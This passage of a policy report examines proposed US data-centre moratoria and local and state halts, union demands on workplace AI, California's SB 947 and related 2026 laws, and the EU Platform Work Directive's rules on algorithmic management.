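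Supporters also think that the people who live beside a data centre should decide whether it gets built. President Trump has said that communities that object want to end up "backwards and poor", and some defenders of the industry argue that a place that refuses data centres should lose access to computing power. Ocasio-Cortez answered them at a committee meeting in July, as her office records in *If Anyone Wants to Live Right Next to One of These* (2026). She said the same argument could apply to Silicon Valley, and asked any colleague who wanted to live next door to a data centre to raise a hand. She was arguing that the people who gain most from AI seldom have to live near the buildings. But if every community could refuse, the country could have too few sites even for uses that most people want, and the bill has no procedure for resolving that.

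Sanders himself stresses the threat to jobs. At a press conference reported in Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, he asked how the country could throw millions of people out of work without planning for it. United Auto Workers president Shawn Fain compared the promises made for AI with those made for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many people blame for lost factory jobs. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, also there, called AI "a worker's issue". Unions disagree, however, about whether to halt construction. Representative André Carson, a cosponsor, concedes in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026) that data centres could create good union jobs as well as eliminate jobs.

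The bill's evidence on jobs comes from the AI industry. It quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who said AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Doctorow would object that Sanders is repeating the industry's sales pitch. If the predictions are right, a construction halt might slow the replacement of workers without preventing it. The halt would limit how fast computing power grows, but employers could go on replacing staff with models that run in existing data centres.

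The best argument for a national halt is that it would give lawmakers more time. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes the aim as giving "democracy a chance to catch up". Legislatures do move more slowly than AI development. The advance in AI that METR measured took 20 months, less time than EU governments had to write the platform work directive into national law. Congress might not use the extra time, but a halt without an end date would at least put it under pressure to do so.

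### Sanders's call to stop development

In August 2026 Sanders went further and called on the chief executives of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", which would mean pausing development. A company could obey the moratorium and still train a more dangerous model in its existing data centres, or it could stop training such models and keep building data centres to serve the models it already has. The moratorium would bind executives by law, whereas the August call was only an appeal. Other members of Congress have drafted separate bills on the most advanced models.

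Sanders has helped to blur the line between halting data centres and halting AI development. His office described the construction bill in March as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", and the bill cites the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The reasoning is that developers need ever more computing power, so limiting construction also limits models. The limit is loose, because developers can improve their methods or shift existing chips from serving customers to training, but it would be easier to enforce than a pause on development. An inspector can see whether a building site is active, whereas regulators would have to define "machines that humans cannot control" and devise tests for them before they could enforce a ban.

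Few politicians will endorse the wider demand. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president about Sanders's call. None backed it, and only one answered the question directly. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Almost nobody criticised it either, so the survey is better evidence of caution than of settled opposition.

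Among the presidential hopefuls, only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had supported some kind of data centre pause, though Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said there should be no data centres "in communities that don't want them". Candidates in the 2026 midterms, including some Republicans, went further. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Otterbein and Thompson that Democrats risked letting Vice President JD Vance claim the issue first.

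A Fox News poll they cite, which found that 70% of voters oppose an AI data centre in their own community, helps explain the difference. People can oppose a data centre nearby without wanting a national freeze, let alone a stop to AI research. A candidate who opposes a data centre can seek support from its neighbours, but there is no equivalent group of voters for a pause in model development.

### What local and state halts have achieved

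The usual figures on blocked projects come from Data Center Watch. The AI company 10a Labs runs it, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026). Each quarter it lists the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed and adds up their value. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. Active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 that quarter. For April to June, the tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

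Headlines often shorten "blocked or delayed" to "blocked", which overstates the value of the projects stopped. The tracker's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion over two years. If the proportions were the same in 2026, the $198 billion for the first half of the year would include perhaps $55 billion of blocked projects.

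It is also hard to say what caused a delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centre projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, and attributes the delays to shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. A developer who can't get a transformer may lose little by waiting for a planning dispute to end. The opposition hasn't turned investors away either, since investment was still rising according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

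Formal moratoria are easier to verify. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria in March 2026, and by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). The table lists a sample of the local measures and the two statewide ones.

| Place | Start (2026) | Length | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One year | Google's proposal for a $2 billion site in a neighbouring city |
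| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | Time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| New York State | 14 July | Up to one year | Study of effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals |
| Texas | 3 August | Until state audits finish | Checks on power, water and tax breaks |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six months | Developers' approaches to nearby communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

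Several of these places, including Harpersville and Independence County, adopted moratoria before any developer had proposed a project, so the number of moratoria overstates how much construction they have prevented. A moratorium does give a small council time to write rules before it has to deal with a large company and its lawyers.

Maine nearly became the first state to halt data centres when its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on sites above 20 megawatts. Governor Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Maine still abolished its tax incentives for data centres and set up a council to recommend rules (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Opponents of data centres therefore got some of what they might have sought in exchange for dropping the moratorium.

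New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a temporary halt by executive order, which did not require a vote. The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, two and a half times the federal bill's threshold. It came with plans to reconsider developers' tax breaks and make them contribute to grid upgrades. Some legislators want stricter, permanent rules. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with such rules was on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December. If she signs it, New York will have gone from a temporary halt to lasting regulation in under six months, the sequence Sanders wants from Congress.

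The Texas halt is more surprising because a Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered it. He stopped approvals until the state's utility regulator and grid operator had audited every data centre seeking a grid connection. Developers must disclose their tax breaks, power use and water use, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). In September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as one of a series of escalating moves before the November election. About 300 large projects could face delays, but many others fall outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

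In early September these were the only two statewide halts. At least 15 states had bills to impose one, but Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) gave few if any a chance of becoming law soon. It rated New Hampshire the most likely to follow, because its Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, planned to put a moratorium in her next budget. New Hampshire has almost no data centres, so a halt there would cost the industry little.

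Both statewide orders concern electricity, water and public money. Neither requires safer AI products, protection for workers or a public share of the profits before building can resume. The existing halts therefore put pressure on the industry over its data centres, but have not yet given the left any leverage over what companies do with AI.

### Elsewhere, "then what?" and China

Critics say that a halt in one place merely moves construction to another. Superior's moratorium, for example, has no force in Hermantown, Minnesota, where Google made its proposal. Moving a project far enough away satisfies residents who object to noise or a drained aquifer, but it does nothing to address concerns about the climate or jobs.

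Supporters can answer that this is a reason for a federal law, which would leave projects no other state to move to. Halts can also spread. Long and Webb (2026), in *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, report that AI advocates feared New York's order would embolden Democrats across the country to add restrictions. They would have had less to fear if they had expected every project to move to a neighbouring state. Three weeks later, Texas became the next state to act, and it is one of the places where displaced projects might have gone.

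Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago and possible presidential candidate, raised a different objection when Otterbein and Thompson asked about Sanders's call: "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wants to know how the time gained would produce a plan for the country's energy needs. He proposes reforming permitting and making the largest technology companies pay for upgrades to the energy system. Turner Lee and West (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, make a similar point in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

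The moratorium bill answers "then what?" with a list of outcomes that must follow, but it leaves the means to later laws. It requires that data centres not raise utility bills but proposes no method of setting rates, and it requires policies against job displacement but names none. New York's order meets Emanuel's challenge better because it comes with a study, a time limit and specific proposals on grid costs and tax. Emanuel's alternative is narrower than the bill, however, because it deals with energy and leaves out workers and the safety of the models, which are the reasons Sanders gives for wanting a halt.

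The objection about China is harder to answer. If American companies stop building and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead, and with it some of its influence over how the world uses AI. The sponsors respond with a clause in the bill that would ban exports of chips, servers and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment. They aim to end the race by denying other countries the equipment to compete. Shuler questions whether there is such a race, and calls the rush to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous".

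The export ban would hurt China's developers to the extent that they depend on American hardware, but it would not affect chips that China makes itself. Hardly any country requires government approval of AI products, protection against job displacement and a local veto over data centres, so the ban would cover nearly the whole world, including American allies, as soon as the bill took effect. Governments in Europe and Asia would then have a strong reason to buy from other suppliers.

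The bill's quotations also support an international agreement, which it does not provide for, rather than a halt by one country. It cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of slowing down, but both men said they would favour it if other countries did the same. A one-year halt in New York would do little to set the United States back in a contest with China, but a national halt with no end date could set it back much further, and nothing in the bill would lift the halt if China pulled ahead.

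## American unions' rules for AI at work

American unions disagree about building data centres but largely agree on what limits to put on employers' use of AI. The AFL-CIO set out those limits on 15 October 2025 in its Workers First Initiative on AI. Within a year its California federation, whose unions have 2.3 million members, had got parts of the programme into law, though in a much weaker form than it first asked for.

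### The AFL-CIO's principles

The initiative consists of a four-page statement, the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists eight priorities, and a campaign to educate and mobilise union members. The AFL-CIO also meant the statement to guide the task force of state federations it had set up that summer to lobby for AI laws.

| Priority | What the AFL-CIO asks for |
|---|---|
| Bargaining rights | Employers negotiate with unions over new technology; workers get advance notice of job cuts, income support and retraining; no use of AI to stop workers organising |
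| Limits on harmful use | Workers opt in to data collection; a person reviews automated decisions; workers can appeal decisions on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing; employers test systems before and during use; whistleblowers have protection |
| Copyright | Developers get consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work |
| Training | Apprenticeships and programmes run with unions, in place of quick courses |
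| Research | Unions take part in AI research that taxpayers fund |
| Transparency and liability | Employers explain decisions in plain terms; workers may override AI on professional judgement; companies whose systems cause harm pay significant penalties |
| Public purchasing | Government agencies negotiate with their staff's unions before adopting AI tools |
| Civil rights and democracy | A bar on discriminatory algorithms; serious consequences for using AI to undermine elections |

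Bargaining comes first, and most of the other headings also give unions a role in designing systems, training workers or advising on government purchases. That partly reflects self-interest, since unions run a large network of training centres, but nurses and warehouse workers also often know things about their jobs that software designers don't.

The statement doesn't specify the length of the notice period or the size of the penalties, as a statute would have to. It also objects to employers using AI to cut millions of jobs, but proposes no rule that would stop them. Its demands for human review and appeal are much closer to something a legislature could enact.

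Those demands don't depend on forecasts of mass unemployment either, because a scoring system can treat a worker unfairly even if total employment never falls. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reported the launch alongside research from the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no clear disruption of the labour market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT appeared.

### The letter to Congress

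In April 2026 forty organisations took a shorter list to Congress. The AFL-CIO signed, as did unions of service workers, communications workers and screenwriters, along with civil rights groups and think tanks. The text, in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), makes these requests:

- Pass federal AI legislation soon, with its effects on workers at the centre.
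- Guarantee a baseline of protection in every state, since some states are doing nothing.
- Make the federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further.
- Avoid a narrow or rigid framework that new tools would quickly make obsolete.
- In the House Democrats' AI commission, give most weight to members who know about labour protections.

The last request concerns the commission that Heer had criticised for its business-friendly members. The letter praises existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour market data without naming them, and it proposes no specific rule on dismissal, monitoring or pay, which probably made it easier to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter cited in the moratorium bill, added its name in May.

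As evidence of public support, the letter cites polling in which 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted new regulations to protect society from AI. Support for regulation in general doesn't show that voters would back a costly rule on employers, and Congress has not passed one.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

California's SB 7, which state senator Jerry McNerney called the No Robo Bosses Act, had already reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025. (Senator Markey's No Robot Bosses Act is a separate, federal bill.) The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have made employers warn workers 30 days before introducing an automated decision system that affected almost any aspect of their jobs, such as pay, hours, tasks or training. It would also have made employers keep a list of every such system and tell job applicants when software would help judge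 them.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, two days before the AFL-CIO launched its initiative. *SB 947* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints his reasons. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but he thought the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used harmless tools. He also disliked a clause that barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input, because employers can use ratings to help reward good staff.

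McNerney returned on 2 February 2026 with SB 947, which the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored. He dropped SB 7's advance notice and duty to tell applicants, but added other provisions, including a ban on software that predicts workers' behaviour. By March the new bill was in some ways tougher than SB 7, which Newsom had rejected. The March column below follows the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), and the last column the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

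| | SB 7, vetoed 2025 | SB 947 in March 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days | None | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | No | No |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | Not as the only or main input | No limit |
| Predicting behaviour | No predicting or profiling of workers for using their legal rights | No predicting of behaviour, beliefs or emotions | No "predict and take adverse action" against workers for using their legal rights |
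| Pay based on personal data | No specific limit | Only if the employer can justify the difference | No specific limit |
| When a person must check | When the employer relies primarily on the software | Whenever the software assists | When the employer relies primarily on the software |
| What the person must do | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, if need be from the software's own data |
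| What the worker can see | A copy of 12 months of her data | A copy of her data, the output and the supporting evidence | A description of her data |
| Who can enforce it | Officials | Officials and the worker | Officials |

SB 7 would have banned profiling workers for exercising their rights, whether or not the employer acted on the profile. The signed text of SB 947 changes "or" to "and" in the line about prediction, so an employer seems to break the rule only if it also punishes someone. Perceptyx, a firm that analyses staff surveys, sells a "union vulnerability index" that flags the groups or sites most likely to organise. A company that used such an index to decide where to send anti-union consultants, but disciplined nobody, might well comply with SB 947.

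The exclusion of independent contractors matters more. The unions had argued for the bill by describing Amazon Flex drivers, contractors who get delivery work through an app and can lose it automatically after delays caused by traffic or a locked gate. The signed law doesn't protect them. Uber and Lyft had asked for the exclusion, arguing that California already had separate rules on drivers' appeals and their right to bargain.

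SB 947 improves on SB 7 in two ways. An employer may not use the software's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. In a dispute, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the software.

The Assembly passed the final version by 53 votes to 14 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on 30 September.

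### A dismissal under SB 947

Suppose Ana packs orders in a Californian warehouse. Her handheld scanner records every minute she scans nothing, and the company's software recommends dismissal for anyone who reaches 30 such minutes on three days in a year. Amazon workers described a similar rule in filings with the National Labor Relations Board, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). Ana reaches the limit after SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, but her scanner had a flat battery on the third day.

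The company might first argue that the law doesn't apply. SB 947 covers any process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produces a score, classification or recommendation and helps make a decision about people. It excludes calculators and databases. A program that adds up idle minutes is simple, but it also recommends dismissing someone, so it probably counts as data analytics. The definition is wider than the EU AI Act's, which excludes some such tools.

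The law bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. A company breaks it if its system emails an employee a dismissal letter without anyone looking at the case. This is the simplest part of the law and the easiest to comply with, since adding one person to the process is enough.

Suppose a manager approves the recommendation knowing nothing else about Ana. The company has then relied "primarily" on the software, so it must have a person corroborate the decision and must notify her. If the manager had already warned Ana about careless packing and the idle time merely added to the case, the company could say that the software was secondary, and it would then not have to do either. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the Labor Commissioner and the courts will have to decide how much the software must contribute to a decision for these requirements to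 apply.

The rule on proof should discourage companies from denying that they relied on the software. Once someone shows that the company used it, the company has to show either that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it carried out the check and gave the notice. The clause refers at one point to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and leaves out termination, apparently because the drafters removed "deactivation" elsewhere and missed it here. An employer could argue that the rule doesn't cover dismissals, though the rest of the sentence suggests that it does.

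**Corroboration.** The reviewer may consult supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, Ana's work, other workers or witnesses. The reviewer may also rely on "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output", which in Ana's case is the scanner log. The log shows 30 minutes without a scan on the third day, as the software reported, so a reviewer who looks only at the log will confirm the mistake. A short conversation with her supervisor would reveal the flat battery, but the law doesn't require one. As late as June, the bill would have required an independent investigation.

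The European Parliament wanted reviewers to have the competence and authority to correct a system, but SB 947 requires only "a human". The reviewer needs no training and may have taken part in the original decision. If the reviewer discovers the flat battery, the company may not use the recommendation against Ana. It could still dismiss her on other grounds, because SB 947 doesn't require a good reason for firing someone.

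**Notice.** When the company tells Ana she has lost her job, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must name someone she can contact and state that the company relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the company may not retaliate if she uses her rights. Ana can then ask for "a meaningful, objective description" of the data about her. SB 947 doesn't give her a right to see the raw log or learn who made the software. It also doesn't give her a right of appeal, though the AFL-CIO had asked for one.

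**Penalties.** Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, which is less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. If a company wrongly dismissed 100 people and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe $50,000. Officials can also sue for punitive damages, legal fees and an order to stop the practice, which could cost a large company far more.

Ana can complain to the Labor Commissioner, but the bill uses "may" enforce where SB 7 used "shall", so the commissioner can decline. The attorney general and local prosecutors can also enforce the law. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office (2026), confirms that the bill gives workers no private right of action. Ana might still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf over some breaches of labour law.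 Otherwise, she needs an official with time to take her case.

Unions can waive SB 947 through a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly, covers pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". Because the law doesn't define how much protection is enough, a weak union might give up statutory rights for a vague promise. A strong union could get a real right of appeal in exchange for the waiver.

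### Layoffs, emotions and bathrooms

Newsom signed three other union-sponsored bills on employers' use of technology on the same day. They too had lost much of their content.

| Law | Earlier version | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 951, layoffs | 90 days' notice when AI displaces 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce; affected workers can bid for other jobs | Existing 60-day notices of mass layoffs must describe AI's part in them |
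| AB 1883, surveillance | No emotion or gait recognition, no neural data, little facial recognition, no inferring union activity; workers can sue | No AI tools that infer emotions or collect neural data |
| AB 1331, private areas | No monitoring in bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces or cafeterias | No monitoring in bathrooms |

California already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within a month. As introduced, SB 951 would have given workers displaced by AI another month's notice (Fisher Phillips, *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*, 2026). By late June, the sponsors had accepted 60 days and a threshold of 50 workers, and the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Hardly any employer would have admitted to that, since most layoffs have more than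 one cause.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed folding the bill into the existing layoff law and covering layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation (*SB 951*, 2026). Under the signed version (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026), an employer making such layoffs must head its notice "This notice is for a technology displacement" and give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs, the tasks it will automate and the type of system involved. The state will publish summaries every quarter.

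The law's value lies in the figures it could produce, since it gives no worker more time or another job. Those figures will depend on employers' honesty. The committee cited a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders" than other reasons. An employer might boast about AI to investors but leave it out of a notice that its workers and the local newspaper will read. The figures will also miss companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off. The sponsors had wanted companies to give notice when they permanently stopped hiring, but the legislature asked only for a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

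The signed text of AB 1883, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans AI tools that recognise or predict an employee's emotional state. It also bans collecting neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or nerves. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the example of software that monitored call-centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana, checked whether they sounded cheerful enough and reported to supervisors which workers had needed the most correction.

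Employers had argued that a wider ban would catch useful tools, such as cameras that detect dangerous driving or software that detects shouts for help. The final law does not prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". An earlier draft clearly barred even safety tools from inferring emotions. The final wording is less clear, and an employer could try to read it as permission to monitor anger or stress for safety reasons.

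Sources also disagree about whether employees can sue. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) told its members that they could, but the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883* reports that a Senate committee had removed that right. The hospital association appears to be correct, because the law gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. But one remaining clause mentions an employee recovering a penalty, so lawyers may argue about it.

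AB 1331 shrank the most. In mid-2025 it covered six kinds of private area and barred employers from recording how often workers used them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. Its supporters couldn't get it through the Senate that year. The version that passed in 2026 covers only bathrooms and lets employees leave tracking devices outside, with exceptions for some badges and alarms, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). California already banned audio and video recording in workplace toilets and changing rooms, so the new law mainly adds limits on other devices, such as sensors and scanners.

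AB 1331 bars employers from tracking workers inside the bathroom, but employers may still check when a worker enters and leaves, and count the minutes. In the Amazon documents, those minutes counted as time off task, and workers reported being afraid to go.

SB 947 regulates only how an employee loses a job, but some of the less publicised bills Newsom signed that month go further and protect particular jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops the California State University from replacing teaching staff with AI and another that requires public school employees to be people. A third, which the nurses' union sponsored, keeps clinical decisions with licensed health professionals.

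### What employers say it will cost

The California Chamber of Commerce led a large coalition against SB 947. It argued that the bill would burden businesses of every size, punish small mistakes with lawsuits and discourage tools that might reduce bias in decisions about staff. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the coalition objected that the spring version would require an employer to investigate whether software had contributed 1% or 99% of a decision. It also said that a ban on prediction could stop banks from using systems that detect fraud by their own staff, and that handing over evidence could expose confidential interviews.

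Those complaints were reasonable, and the legislature resolved nearly all of them. It restored the word "primarily", dropped the ban on prediction and required a description of the worker's data instead of the evidence. It also removed contractors from the bill, along with the worker's right to sue. Estimates of the bill's burden from before the summer are therefore a poor guide to the burden of the law that Newsom signed.

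The law still places some burdens on employers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advised clients to list all their systems, train the managers who make decisions, write procedures for overriding the software and keep records of each review. The law has no exemption for small employers, and a small firm that bought one scheduling program may find this work irritating. Cities and counties complained that they would have to pay for compliance while losing federal money, and that nobody had shown they were misusing such systems. The law was written for employers that fire people without reading their files. An employer that already reads the file before firing someone has to add only a notice, a record and an answer to any request for data.

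SB 947 imposes duties on managers who rely on software but not on those who act on their own prejudice, so some workers could be worse off under the bill if the software is less biased than their manager. Discrimination law applies in both cases, but a worker may find it easier to prove bias from a scoring system's records than from a manager's memory. That is a reason to give workers access to the records, but the legislature cut back that access at employers' request.

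### Whether human review works

The more serious objection is that reviewers will approve whatever the software recommends. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about staff. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without any human input. If those figures are right, the ban on relying solely on software affects about 12% of managers. Another 48% use AI but already involve a person, so the law's effect on them depends on how well that person checks the software's recommendations.

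In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations from résumés of similar quality. Some participants worked without AI, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either neutral or favoured a particular racial group. Participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when the AI was biased. Some followed the AI even when they thought its advice was poor.

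Better software may make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, accepted the recommendation more readily, and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. As systems improve, the remaining errors could become harder for reviewers to catch.

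*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly on tasks that involved making decisions. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

None of these experiments tested dismissals, and a supervisor who knows the worker has information that a stranger reading résumés lacks. Ana's supervisor, for example, may remember the flat battery. Such information can add to what the software has, but only if the review includes it. The independent investigation in the earlier bill would have made that likely. The signed law allows this but also permits a review that checks the software against its own data, which seems the least likely kind to find an error.

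The reviewer also needs the power to stop the process. The Senate labour committee recounted the case of Ibrahim Diallo, whose employer's computer system dismissed him after a manager who had been laid off failed to renew Diallo's contract in the system. Diallo's pass stopped working, the system closed his accounts and guards escorted him out. His current manager knew it was a mistake but could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to find the cause. SB 947 would help in such cases by barring employers from using an output that a reviewer finds to be wrong.

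Fisher Phillips warned employers in February that a manager's click on "approve" probably wouldn't satisfy the bill. The legislature later weakened the review requirement, so employers have a better chance of defending a quick check under the signed text. The Labor Commissioner could still require more than a click, because the notice must state that a person "reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output". Early rulings on what counts as corroboration may help workers more than the $500 penalty.

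### Other states

McNerney's office described SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the country. Older state laws are narrower. HRKatha notes that Illinois limits AI analysis of video interviews and Maryland restricts facial recognition. Both rules apply to job applicants, a group that SB 947 leaves out. Colorado's original AI Act also covered employment, but the state has since replaced it with a weaker law. The AFL-CIO counted about 40 states that had passed some AI legislation by October 2025, though this includes laws on deepfakes and other matters that have little to do with work.

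Massachusetts is the next target. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the state's labour federation, called on her state to act after Newsom signed SB 947. She co-chairs the AFL-CIO's task force with her Californian counterpart, Lorena Gonzalez. Massachusetts lawmakers could copy the signed version or start from the March draft, which included an independent investigation and a right to sue. Fisher Phillips expected the Justice Department to challenge state laws like California's in court. The FRONTIER Act would threaten them less, because it would not override state rules for employers.

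## European rules for algorithmic management and platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get jobs through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It gives them several rights that California's SB 947 leaves out, including written reasons for losing their work and a chance to have the decision reviewed. European unions want similar rules for all employees, but the timing is awkward because most EU governments have just missed the deadline for carrying out the directive.

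The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It excludes sites whose main purpose is renting out property or reselling goods. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), EU governments use an estimate of 28.3 million platform workers in 2022. The figure of 43 million often reported in the news began as a forecast for 2025. About 93% of platform workers are formally self-employed, but perhaps 5 million of them actually work under a company's control.

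### The presumption of employment

A courier who counts as self-employed generally has no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or paid holiday. Under the directive, if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove that she isn't. Courts must look mainly at how she actually works, including any use of algorithms to organise the work, whatever her contract calls her. She can start the case herself, and a labour authority must act if it suspects a platform of misclassifying someone.

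The presumption is weaker than its name suggests, because the courier still has to point to facts that show control, and each country decides which facts count. The Commission's original 2021 proposal listed five signs of control, any two of which would have been enough, but the final text has no common list. The same work for the same app could therefore make someone an employee in one country and a contractor in another. Countries also don't have to apply the presumption in tax and social security cases. For people already working through a platform on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

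Shifting the burden of proof should still help, because the platform holds most of the records of how it assigns and prices work. Court cases without that help have been slow. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are still seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the company. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes that case and a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage. Both authors belong to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and the survey covers only two cities, but the gap between those earnings and the minimum wage is large enough to explain why employment status matters so much to unions.

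### What platforms may not collect and must disclose

Most of the rules on algorithms also protect people who really are self-employed. They begin with data that a platform's automated systems may not handle:

- a worker's emotional or psychological state
- private conversations, including those with other workers or a union
- anything about the worker while she is neither working nor offering to work
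- data used to predict whether she will join a union, strike or use other fundamental rights
- data used to infer sensitive facts such as her health, ethnic origin, migration status or religion
- biometric data used to identify her by searching a database of other people's

The fourth ban applies to the prediction itself. A platform that scored its couriers by their likelihood of striking would break the rule even if it punished nobody, whereas a violation of SB 947 seems to require some punishment as well. The last ban rules out searching for a face among many, but seems to allow an app to compare a courier's selfie with her own stored photograph.

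Platforms must also tell people which automated systems they use, what data those systems use, and which factors matter most. They must do this by the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever someone asks. Human Rights Watch interviewed drivers in about a dozen countries who accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. With the list of factors, a driver could check whether refusals count against her, though the platform could go on counting them. The directive also lets her take her ratings to another app, which makes it easier to leave.

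### How a suspension would work

Under the Italian law that implements the directive, software may recommend suspending a courier's account, but a person has to decide. If a platform suspends a courier in Milan after customers report missing meals and its software flags her for fraud, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a named contact, who must have the training and authority to do the job. She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

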